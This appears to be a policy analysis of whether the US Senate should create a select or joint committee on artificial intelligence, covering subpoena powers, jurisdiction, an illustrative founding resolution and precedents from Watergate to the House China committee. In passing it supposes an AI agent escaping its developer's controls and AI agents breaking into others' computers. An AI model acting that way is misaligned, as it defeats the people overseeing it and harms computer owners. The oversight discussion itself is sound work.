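The Senate can refer the case to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution. Deliberately defying a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. But the department can decline to prosecute, as it did in 2024 when the House referred Merrick Garland, then the attorney general. In 2027 Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to charge an AI executive, and its decision might depend on how well the executive got on with the White House. A prosecution also punishes the witness without necessarily producing the documents.

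Alternatively, the Senate can direct its lawyers to ask a federal court in Washington to order compliance. The law that allows these suits covers select committees, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §1365*. The case can continue after a Congress ends if the Senate or the committee tells the court it still wants the material, so a company couldn't avoid complying just by waiting for the next election.

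The Senate used both options in 2024 against Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital company. Its health committee subpoenaed him on 25 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). He did not appear at the committee's September hearing, and the full Senate voted unanimously to hold him in contempt. On 30 September he sued the committee, arguing that the subpoena violated his right against self-incrimination. By then, more than two months after the subpoena, the committee still did not have his testimony.

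An AI company could not make the same argument about its records, because only people have the right against self-incrimination. Its chief executive could still refuse to answer questions. A committee can ask a court to order testimony in return for immunity, which stops prosecutors from using that testimony against the witness. Two-thirds of the committee's members must approve the request.

The committee would find it hardest to get records from the Trump administration. The law on civil suits does not cover federal officials who withhold material in their official capacity and claim a governmental privilege. An AI committee would very likely want to know how the Commerce Department tests frontier models, and officials there might claim such a privilege. Even when Congress can sue an official, a final ruling may come too late to be useful, according to the Congressional Research Service's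 *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*.

In theory the Senate could arrest and hold a defiant witness itself, but Garvey (2019) describes this power as "long-dormant". More practically, Democrats could use their 56 votes to delay the president's nominees to the Commerce Department until it handed over the records.

### Classified information, staff and money

Senators can see classified information because of their office, but their staff need security clearances. The committee would also need a secure room and rules about who can enter it. The founding resolution could provide for all of this, but it could not force the president to share a particular secret.

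Much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons or cyberattacks is likely to be classified. A select committee could get access to it more easily if some of its members also sat on the Intelligence Committee, which already has cleared staff and works regularly with the spy agencies.

The committee's budget would come from the contingent fund. Its Republican members could ask for at least a third of the staff money, excluding what pays for shared administrative work. Two sets of investigators would cost more than one, but they could check each other's work.

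The committee could also borrow experts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, can lend staff to a committee for up to a year. Federal agencies can also lend staff if the Rules Committee gives written permission. An engineer from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would know a great deal about testing frontier models, but would be in an awkward position if the committee was investigating the center.

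### Investigating and legislating

Every committee can make recommendations, but a select committee can receive bills or report them to the full Senate only if the Senate gives it that jurisdiction. Otherwise, the presiding officer refers AI bills to the standing committees.

The Senate's rules don't assign artificial intelligence to any standing committee. The presiding officer refers each bill according to its main subject. A bill on testing standards would probably go to Commerce, one on chip exports to Banking, and one on copyright in training data to Judiciary. To give a new committee jurisdiction over AI, the Senate would therefore have to decide which kinds of bill to move to it.

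There are three broad ways to do this:

- *Share them.* The select committee and a standing committee both consider the same bill. Neither loses it, but either can hold it up unless it has a deadline.
- *Take turns.* One committee finishes with the bill and passes it to the other. The Small Business Committee has an arrangement like this, in which another committee's chair can ask to review the parts of a bill that fall outside small business policy.
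- *Move them entirely.* The select committee gets all bills of a certain kind. This is the clearest arrangement, but the standing committees would resist it most.

Moving bills entirely to the new committee might require the Senate to amend its standing rules, which set out each committee's subjects, and ending debate on that change would take a two-thirds vote. Drafters could try to avoid this with a standing order, which binds the Senate without changing the text of the rules and needs only 60 votes to end debate. But opponents could argue that the order was in effect a rule change.

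The power to investigate may be more useful to the committee than the power to report bills. Reporting bills would save one step, but the AI bills of 2024 stalled after their committees had approved them. The chairs of other committees would also find the power to investigate much easier to accept.

### Creating a joint committee

Van Hollen's joint committee would need the House's agreement. Congress usually creates such a committee with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt in the same form and the president does not sign. It can also create one by law, but Trump could veto the bill.

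Democrats will control the House, where a simple majority can pass almost anything, but opponents in the Senate could filibuster a concurrent resolution just as they could a simple resolution. A joint committee would therefore need the same four Republican senators, and the two chambers would also have to agree on seats, funding and who would be chair.

It could also be unclear whether a joint committee's subpoenas would remain in force after a Congress ends. The Senate regards itself as a continuing body because only about a third of its seats are up at each election, but some court decisions suggest that House subpoenas expire with each Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The resolution would need to make clear who had issued a joint subpoena and who could enforce it. Otherwise, a company might try to delay until the Congress ends in January 2029.

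Joint committees usually can't report bills, so their recommendations go to the standing committees of both chambers. This would suit Van Hollen's plan to leave the more advanced bills to existing committees. A temporary joint committee could also test whether a permanent one would be worthwhile. The *Restore Resolution*, a draft plan from Senator Rounds' office for reviewing federal regulations, would require a joint select committee to study this question, among others.

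### An illustrative resolution for an AI committee

The outline below is an illustration, not a proposal by Hickenlooper, Gallego or anyone else. The sums and membership numbers are invented. Each clause comes with options a drafter might consider.

1. *Subject.* "The Senate establishes a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to investigate..."
   - "...serious AI incidents and automated AI research." The committee could start quickly and would threaten few other committees, but it could do little about jobs or energy bills.
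   - "...the development and use of frontier models." It could question both a developer and the companies that use its models. Older or simpler systems would be outside its jurisdiction, even if they did serious harm.
   - "...artificial intelligence and its effects." Hardly any witness could claim to be outside its jurisdiction, but nearly every committee chair would have a reason to oppose it.

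2. *Members.* "The committee shall have..."
   - "...nine members, five from the majority party and four from the minority." Democrats could act alone, and Republicans could dismiss the results.
   - "...eight members, four from each party." Its findings would carry more weight, but it might fail to agree on whom to investigate.
   - "...fourteen members, one from each party on each of seven standing or select committees." Commerce, Judiciary and the others would know what the new committee was doing. Some members might care more about protecting their own committees than about the investigation.

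3. *Leadership.* "The majority leader shall appoint the chair, and..."
   - "...the minority leader shall appoint a vice chair." Someone would clearly be in charge, and Republicans would have a recognised spokesperson.
   - "...the minority leader shall appoint a co-chair with equal powers." Neither party could use the committee for its own campaign, but two people would have to agree on every hearing.

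4. *Subpoenas.* "The chair may issue a subpoena..."
   - "...at any time." The committee could demand an AI agent's logs within hours of an accident, before a company had time to delete them.
   - "...after giving the vice chair three days' notice. If the vice chair objects, the committee shall vote." On the nine-member committee, Democrats would usually win the vote, but the chair would have to defend the subpoena to colleagues first.
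   - "...with the agreement of the vice chair." Republicans would be more likely to support the resolution, but their vice chair could protect a company by refusing.

5. *Depositions.* "The committee may take sworn testimony in private..."
   - "...through its staff, with staff from both parties present." This would let the committee question dozens of engineers.
   - "...with at least one senator present." Senators would hear more of the evidence for themselves, but their schedules would limit the committee to a few witnesses.

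6. *Bills.* "The committee may..."
   - "...recommend legislation to the Senate." Standing committees would keep their bills and could ignore the advice.
   - "...review AI bills for up to 30 days after a standing committee reports them." It would get a chance to improve each bill without blocking it, but every bill could take a month longer.
   - "...receive and report bills on the safety of frontier models." It could turn its own findings into a bill. Commerce would lose some of its most important work, and the resolution would be much harder to pass.

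7. *Staff and money.* "The committee may spend..."
   - "...$6 million a year." At an average cost of $200,000 each, it could hire 30 people, including engineers.
   - "...$1 million a year, and may borrow staff." Five permanent employees would have to rely on experts from elsewhere, some of whom might work for agencies under investigation.

8. *Conflicts of interest.* "Members of the committee..."
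   - "...shall disclose any shares they hold in AI companies." This would exclude nobody but would leave the public to judge whether a senator was biased.
   - "...shall not hold shares in AI companies." The rule would be easy to understand but hard to apply, because most large companies now use AI. Drafters would have to decide which ones counted.

9. *End date.* "The committee shall end..."
   - "...six months after its first meeting." Members would have to work quickly and might not finish a dispute over a single subpoena.
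   - "...on 31 December 2028." It would have nearly two years, but a company could still try to delay until the end.
   - "...when the Senate votes to abolish it." It could follow up on its own recommendations, and the other chairs would see it as a permanent rival.

Under Senate precedent, a special committee ceases to exist when it submits its final report, so the AI committee should call its earlier reports "interim". The Senate can revive an expired committee to let it report, but this takes another resolution, which opponents could filibuster.

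The strongest committee would have a Democratic majority, a chair who can issue subpoenas alone and the power to report bills, but it would probably get the fewest Republican votes. To win four Republicans' support, Democrats would do better to keep the subject narrow, require notice before a subpoena and leave bills with the standing committees. They should resist cutting the budget or the power to take depositions, because without money to hire engineers and without sworn testimony, the committee would learn little that the companies did not want it to know.

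## What do earlier select committees suggest about whether this one would work?

Select committees have a good record of uncovering facts and a weaker one of getting laws passed. The six in the table had very different subjects and powers. None could send a bill to its full chamber, so they all depended on other committees to act on their findings.

| Committee | Vote to create it | Members | Main powers | Fate |
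|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Watergate committee, 1973–74 | Unanimous | 4 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Subpoenas | Closed after its final report |
| Senate Church Committee, 1975–76 | 82–4 | 6 Democrats, 5 Republicans | Subpoenas | Closed, and the Senate created a permanent Intelligence Committee |
| Senate Year 2000 committee, 1998–2000 | Unanimous | 4 Republicans, 3 Democrats, plus 2 ex officio | Hearings and recommendations | Closed on schedule |
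| House global warming committee, 2007–11 | 269–150 | 9 Democrats, 6 Republicans | Subpoenas | Republicans ended it after winning the House |
| House climate crisis committee, 2019–23 | Part of a package of House rules | 9 Democrats, 6 Republicans | Hearings and recommendations, but no subpoenas | Republicans ended it after winning the House |
| House China committee, 2023– | 365–65 | 9 Republicans, 7 Democrats at first; now 13 and 11 | Subpoenas | Democrats will decide in January 2027 |

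The table leaves out many committees that few people remember, and Watergate is a poor guide to how a typical select committee turns out. Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, wrote in the Wilson Center's *Select Panels Offer Speakers Additional Powers and Pitfalls* that four House select committees of the 1970s and 1980s had undermined the work of the standing committees. The House abolished all four in 1993.

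### Watergate and the Church Committee

In June 1972, burglars broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington. In February 1973, the Senate created a committee to investigate the burglary and any cover-up. The committee had a budget of $500,000, nearly $4 million in today's money, according to the Senate's official history, *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*.

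Ted Kennedy had proposed the Watergate committee and by tradition would have led it. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, worried that Kennedy's presidential hopes would make the inquiry look partisan. He instead chose Sam Ervin, a 76-year-old former judge who did not want to be president.

The committee's most important discovery was that President Richard Nixon recorded his own conversations. A lawyer on its Republican staff learned this from a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, in a private interview, and Butterfield repeated it in public three days later. When Nixon refused to hand over the tapes, the committee sued him and lost. A special prosecutor won them in a separate case that the Supreme Court decided in July 1974, and Nixon resigned 16 days after the ruling.

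Reporters, the FBI and a federal judge were all pursuing the burglary before the committee existed, so it did not bring Nixon down alone. But the prosecutor could not have gone to court for the White House tapes if the committee had not revealed that they existed. The episode is also a good argument for staffing an AI committee from both parties and letting the staff question witnesses in private.

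Congress limited campaign contributions in 1974 and passed the Ethics in Government Act in 1978, four years after the Watergate committee's final report. A scandal that forced out a president would probably have led to some laws like these even without a select committee.

The Church Committee is better evidence that a select committee can do what standing committees don't. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led its investigation of the CIA, the FBI and other intelligence agencies. The committee had up to 150 staff, interviewed some 800 people and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. It exposed secret programmes that monitored messages to and from the United States, and documented the FBI's efforts to discredit Martin Luther King and disrupt anti-war groups.

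Senators on the Armed Services and Appropriations committees had been responsible for overseeing the CIA for decades, but they mostly didn't use their authority to ask about these programmes. The Church Committee did have some help, because a *New York Times* article had already exposed CIA spying on anti-war activists, and President Gerald Ford promised the White House would cooperate.

Church worked hard to keep the Republicans' support, and some Democrats criticised him for conceding too much. All 14 of the committee's reports had bipartisan support, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). But Church announced a run for president in March 1976, a month before the final report, and some critics dismissed the inquiry as a way to promote his campaign. Hickenlooper could face a similar charge of political motive, because he hopes to win trust for Democrats.

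Three weeks after the final report, the Senate created the permanent Intelligence Committee, which can report bills. In return, the founding resolution reserved eight of the 15 seats for members of four older committees (Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary) and let standing committees review many of the new committee's bills. The Church Committee's findings were also a major reason Congress passed the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires a special court's approval for some wiretaps. But the Supreme Court had already restricted wiretapping without a warrant in 1972.

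Senators could follow the same order with AI. A temporary committee would investigate first, and the Senate could then use its findings to decide whether to give a permanent committee power over bills.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they would read the year as 1900. Nobody knew how many programs would fail, or whether the failures would shut down power stations and banks. Like AI, the problem was technical, affected most of the economy and fell under many committees.

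Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, first took up the Y2K problem in 1997 as chairman of a Banking subcommittee. The subcommittee held nine hearings but struggled to reach industries outside finance, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Private conversations also suggested that many companies would rather pay a fine than disclose their problems and see their share price fall. AI developers could easily make the same choice about reporting incidents.

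Bennett and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, took their concerns to the Senate's leaders, and in April 1998 the Senate created a special committee with Bennett as chairman. Its initial budget was $575,000 a year (about $1.2 million today), according to Government Executive (1998), and the Senate later increased it. The committee could not report bills, so the leaders picked members who also sat on committees that could, such as Judiciary and Armed Services.

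Its final report lists only 16 staff. Several were on loan from federal agencies. Bennett told the Senate that they brought expertise "we could never have achieved in any other way", according to the Congressional Record. Republican and Democratic staff shared an office. This is an encouraging precedent for a small AI committee, but engineers who understand frontier models are probably harder to borrow than people who could check old software.

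The committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters, which it credited with making the problem a concern for chief executives and not just technicians. Bennett also publicized the problem himself. After he spoke to a Rotary Club in a small Utah town, the mayor said it had never occurred to him that the water purification plant might have a computer problem.

The committee also helped calm people. Bennett had raised the alarm early, but by March 1999 he was complaining about a "cottage industry of panic", and later that year the committee predicted no serious problems in the United States. Late tests suggested that about 0.001 percent of the chips built into machines would fail, compared with earlier forecasts of 2 to 3 percent. An AI committee would need to be as willing to announce that a danger had shrunk, which is awkward for senators who are known for warning about it.

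The United States had only minor failures in the new year, such as late Medicare payments and double charges on some credit cards. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the roughly $100 billion the country spent had been necessary. It is hard to tell how much the committee contributed. President Bill Clinton had appointed a council on the problem two months before the committee existed, and businesses already had strong reasons to fix their computers. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person and also escaped disaster. The committee argued that countries that started late had learned from those that started early, and that many had switched to manual operation. This is plausible, but the committee was judging its own work.

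Two laws followed. The first limited the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith, and the second discouraged lawsuits over computer failures. Bennett introduced the Senate bill that led to the first, and Dodd helped pass the second. Both gave companies protection they wanted, so they are weak evidence that a select committee could get AI developers to accept new duties.

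There is little sign that the standing committees resisted. Bennett's chairman on the Banking Committee had encouraged him to take up the subject, and the new committee had no power over bills and was set to close on 29 February 2000, which it did. Its final report noted that nine congressional committees still oversaw the protection of critical infrastructure, so the select committee had worked around the overlapping jurisdictions without resolving them.

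### The House climate committees

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, created a select committee on global warming in 2007. *Pelosi's first band of climate 'misfits'* (Bravender, 2018) reports that, according to former staff, it was meant to get around John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and defended his state's car industry. Dingell called the new committee "about as useful as a fish with feathers".

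Pelosi had announced from the start that the committee would have no power over bills, but there were still about three weeks of infighting over its authority, Fox News reported. The committee had no hearing room, so its staff had to borrow rooms from other committees, though Energy and Commerce never lent them one.

The House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming held 80 hearings and briefings in four years. In its *Final Staff Report for the 111th Congress* (2011), the committee took some of the credit for stricter fuel economy standards in 2007 and for the climate bill that the House passed in 2009. Rick Boucher, a senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce who had helped write the climate bill, told Bravender he was "hard-pressed to identify anything it accomplished".

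Boucher had an interest in crediting his own committee, but he was probably closer to the truth about the 2009 bill. Henry Waxman, who wanted action on the climate, had replaced Dingell as chairman of Energy and Commerce a few months earlier. Waxman wrote the bill with Edward Markey, who led the select committee and also sat on Energy and Commerce. A sympathetic chairman with power over bills contributed more to the bill than two years of hearings had. Even then, the Senate never voted on the House bill.

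Pelosi revived the idea in 2019 with a weaker committee that had no subpoena power, a limit E&E News described as a concession to the standing committees. One of its nine Democrats was Ben Ray Luján, who has since proposed a Senate panel on AI.

In 2020 the Democrats on the House climate crisis committee published 715 recommendations. More than 300 had become law by December 2022, according to The Hill's *House climate crisis panel outlines milestones ahead of likely dissolution*. Volts explains that Democrats took the recommendations back to their standing committees and put them into bills there. This is the best example of how an AI committee could influence laws without taking jurisdiction from other committees.

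But the figure of 300 exaggerates what the committee achieved. It counts a minor change to a grant programme the same as a huge tax credit, and Democrats would have pursued many of these policies anyway. They could pass the policies because they won the presidency and the Senate in the 2020 election. The largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, needed only a simple majority in the Senate, under a special procedure for taxes and spending. Most AI safety rules would not qualify for that procedure.

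The committee's senior Republican, Garret Graves, said a committee that looked across subjects was important, but doubted that taxpayers had got the best return on their money. His party closed it in January 2023.

### The House China committee

That month the House created a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It won much broader support than the climate committees had, with more than 140 Democrats voting for it, according to Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* (2023). Some worried it would spread Republican conspiracy theories or hostility towards Asian Americans, but the Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, promised it would not.

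The committee did uncover new facts. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credits it with showing that Chinese tax programmes supported exports of fentanyl ingredients, and with getting the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages. The department could do this under existing law, so the committee got a result without new legislation.

Its main legislative success was the 2024 law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's U.S. business or face a ban. The committee's leaders wrote the bill, but Energy and Commerce still had to approve it. The law was an exception. Congress debated more than 800 China-related bills, resolutions and amendments in 2024, and most of the substantive changes it considered never reached the president, according to The Asia Group's *The 119th Congress and China* (2025). Trump then put off enforcing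 the TikTok law. According to NOTUS, a 19-minute video that Republicans released about the committee's work did not mention the law.

House Democrats must now decide whether to keep the committee. Gregory Meeks, who expects to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants that committee to absorb it, as the Taiwanese site Newtalk reported in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Rush Doshi, a former White House official, and Michael Wessel, a consultant, want Democrats to keep it because each of the other committees covers only its own part of China policy. Senators will be considering much the same question about AI while House Democrats settle this dispute.

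### The case for an AI committee

The Banking subcommittee's trouble in 1997 is a good argument for a select committee. Bennett could question bank regulators but had little authority over power companies or hospitals. A senator on Commerce who wanted to examine how one AI model was used in a hospital, a bank and an army base would have the same problem. A select committee with a broad enough mandate could compare all three and notice if the same fault appeared in each.

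One committee would also make better use of scarce experts. Five engineers working together could achieve much more than if each worked for a different committee. They would also remember what a company had told the Senate six months earlier when its executives returned and gave a different account.

A standing committee can't give AI constant attention. The Commerce Committee also handles airlines, railways, telecommunications and fisheries, and a serious plane crash could occupy its staff for weeks. The Year 2000 committee held 35 hearings in less than two years because it had only one subject. An AI committee could keep investigating after press coverage faded, when companies might otherwise stop answering letters.

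An investigation may also change what senators are willing to vote for. Before the Church Committee, few senators knew enough about the intelligence agencies to want a permanent committee to oversee them. A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its developer's controls could similarly lead a Republican who now thinks safety rules are premature to support them.

### The case for relying on existing committees

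A select committee might hire its experts away from existing committees. Bennett's staff director, for example, came from the Banking Committee. If Commerce's best AI lawyer left to become an investigator on the new committee, the Senate would lose someone who could write the bill.

New facts also settle only some disagreements. They could help senators agree on how often AI agents break into other people's computers, or whether outside testers find dangers that companies miss. They would help much less with the dispute over preemption, which is largely about who should hold power.

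The Senate gave the Church Committee a year, but it took 16 months. The Watergate committee was supposed to report by the end of February 1974 but didn't until late June. Ruben Gallego's hope of writing AI laws within six months looks very optimistic by comparison.

Worse, party leaders might use a committee as a substitute for action. Stephen Brown, a former Democratic aide who became an oil lobbyist, told Bravender in 2018 that the planned climate committee would be a "PR safety valve", letting Democrats talk about the climate without passing anything controversial. Brown was not neutral, and the committee's later recommendations suggest he was too cynical. But a leader short of 60 votes for an AI law could be tempted to offer hearings instead, and Hickenlooper's "spotlight" would not prevent that.

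Wolfensberger describes a more useful arrangement, in which standing committees write their own parts of a large bill and a select committee puts them together. The House did this with President Jimmy Carter's energy plan in 1977 and with the creation of the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. An AI committee could combine a testing bill from Commerce with a liability bill from Judiciary and remove any contradictions. The Senate's voting rules would still be an obstacle. The House passed Carter's plan within months, but the Senate split it up, and he did not sign the resulting laws until November 1978.

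The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs, investigating and writing bills. Earlier select committees did best at investigating matters that standing committees had neglected or could see only in part. The case for leaving AI to existing committees is much stronger for writing bills. The Year 2000 committee's experience also suggests that subpoenas matter less when an industry cooperates.

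### Where the comparisons fail

The Year 2000 problem had a deadline that no company could postpone, and a few weeks into January everyone could see that the worst had not happened. AI has no such date. The nearest thing to one is OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, but OpenAI could miss that target or reach it early, and nothing in particular has to go wrong on the day. An AI committee would therefore find it harder to hurry companies along and to know when to close.

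The Watergate and Church committees investigated things people had already done, and their task was to obtain evidence that existed in tapes and files. An AI committee could do the same for an incident such as the Medicare breach in Australia. But much of what worries Hickenlooper has not happened, so there are no records of it to subpoena. For those risks, the committee would have to weigh forecasts from experts who disagree.

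Companies' interests are also different. Businesses didn't profit from having the Year 2000 bug, so those that learned of it usually wanted to fix it. AI developers make money from the same abilities that create the danger, and a company that slows down to make a model safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Publicity and polite letters will probably achieve less with AI developers than they did with businesses in 1999.

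The three Senate committees also began with almost no opposition. Four senators voted against creating the Church Committee, and none voted against the other two. An AI committee approved with only 60 votes could start with as many as 40 senators opposed to it. The House climate committees, which Democrats created largely for their own purposes, closed as soon as Republicans won the House. The Senate Intelligence Committee has survived every change of majority since 1976.
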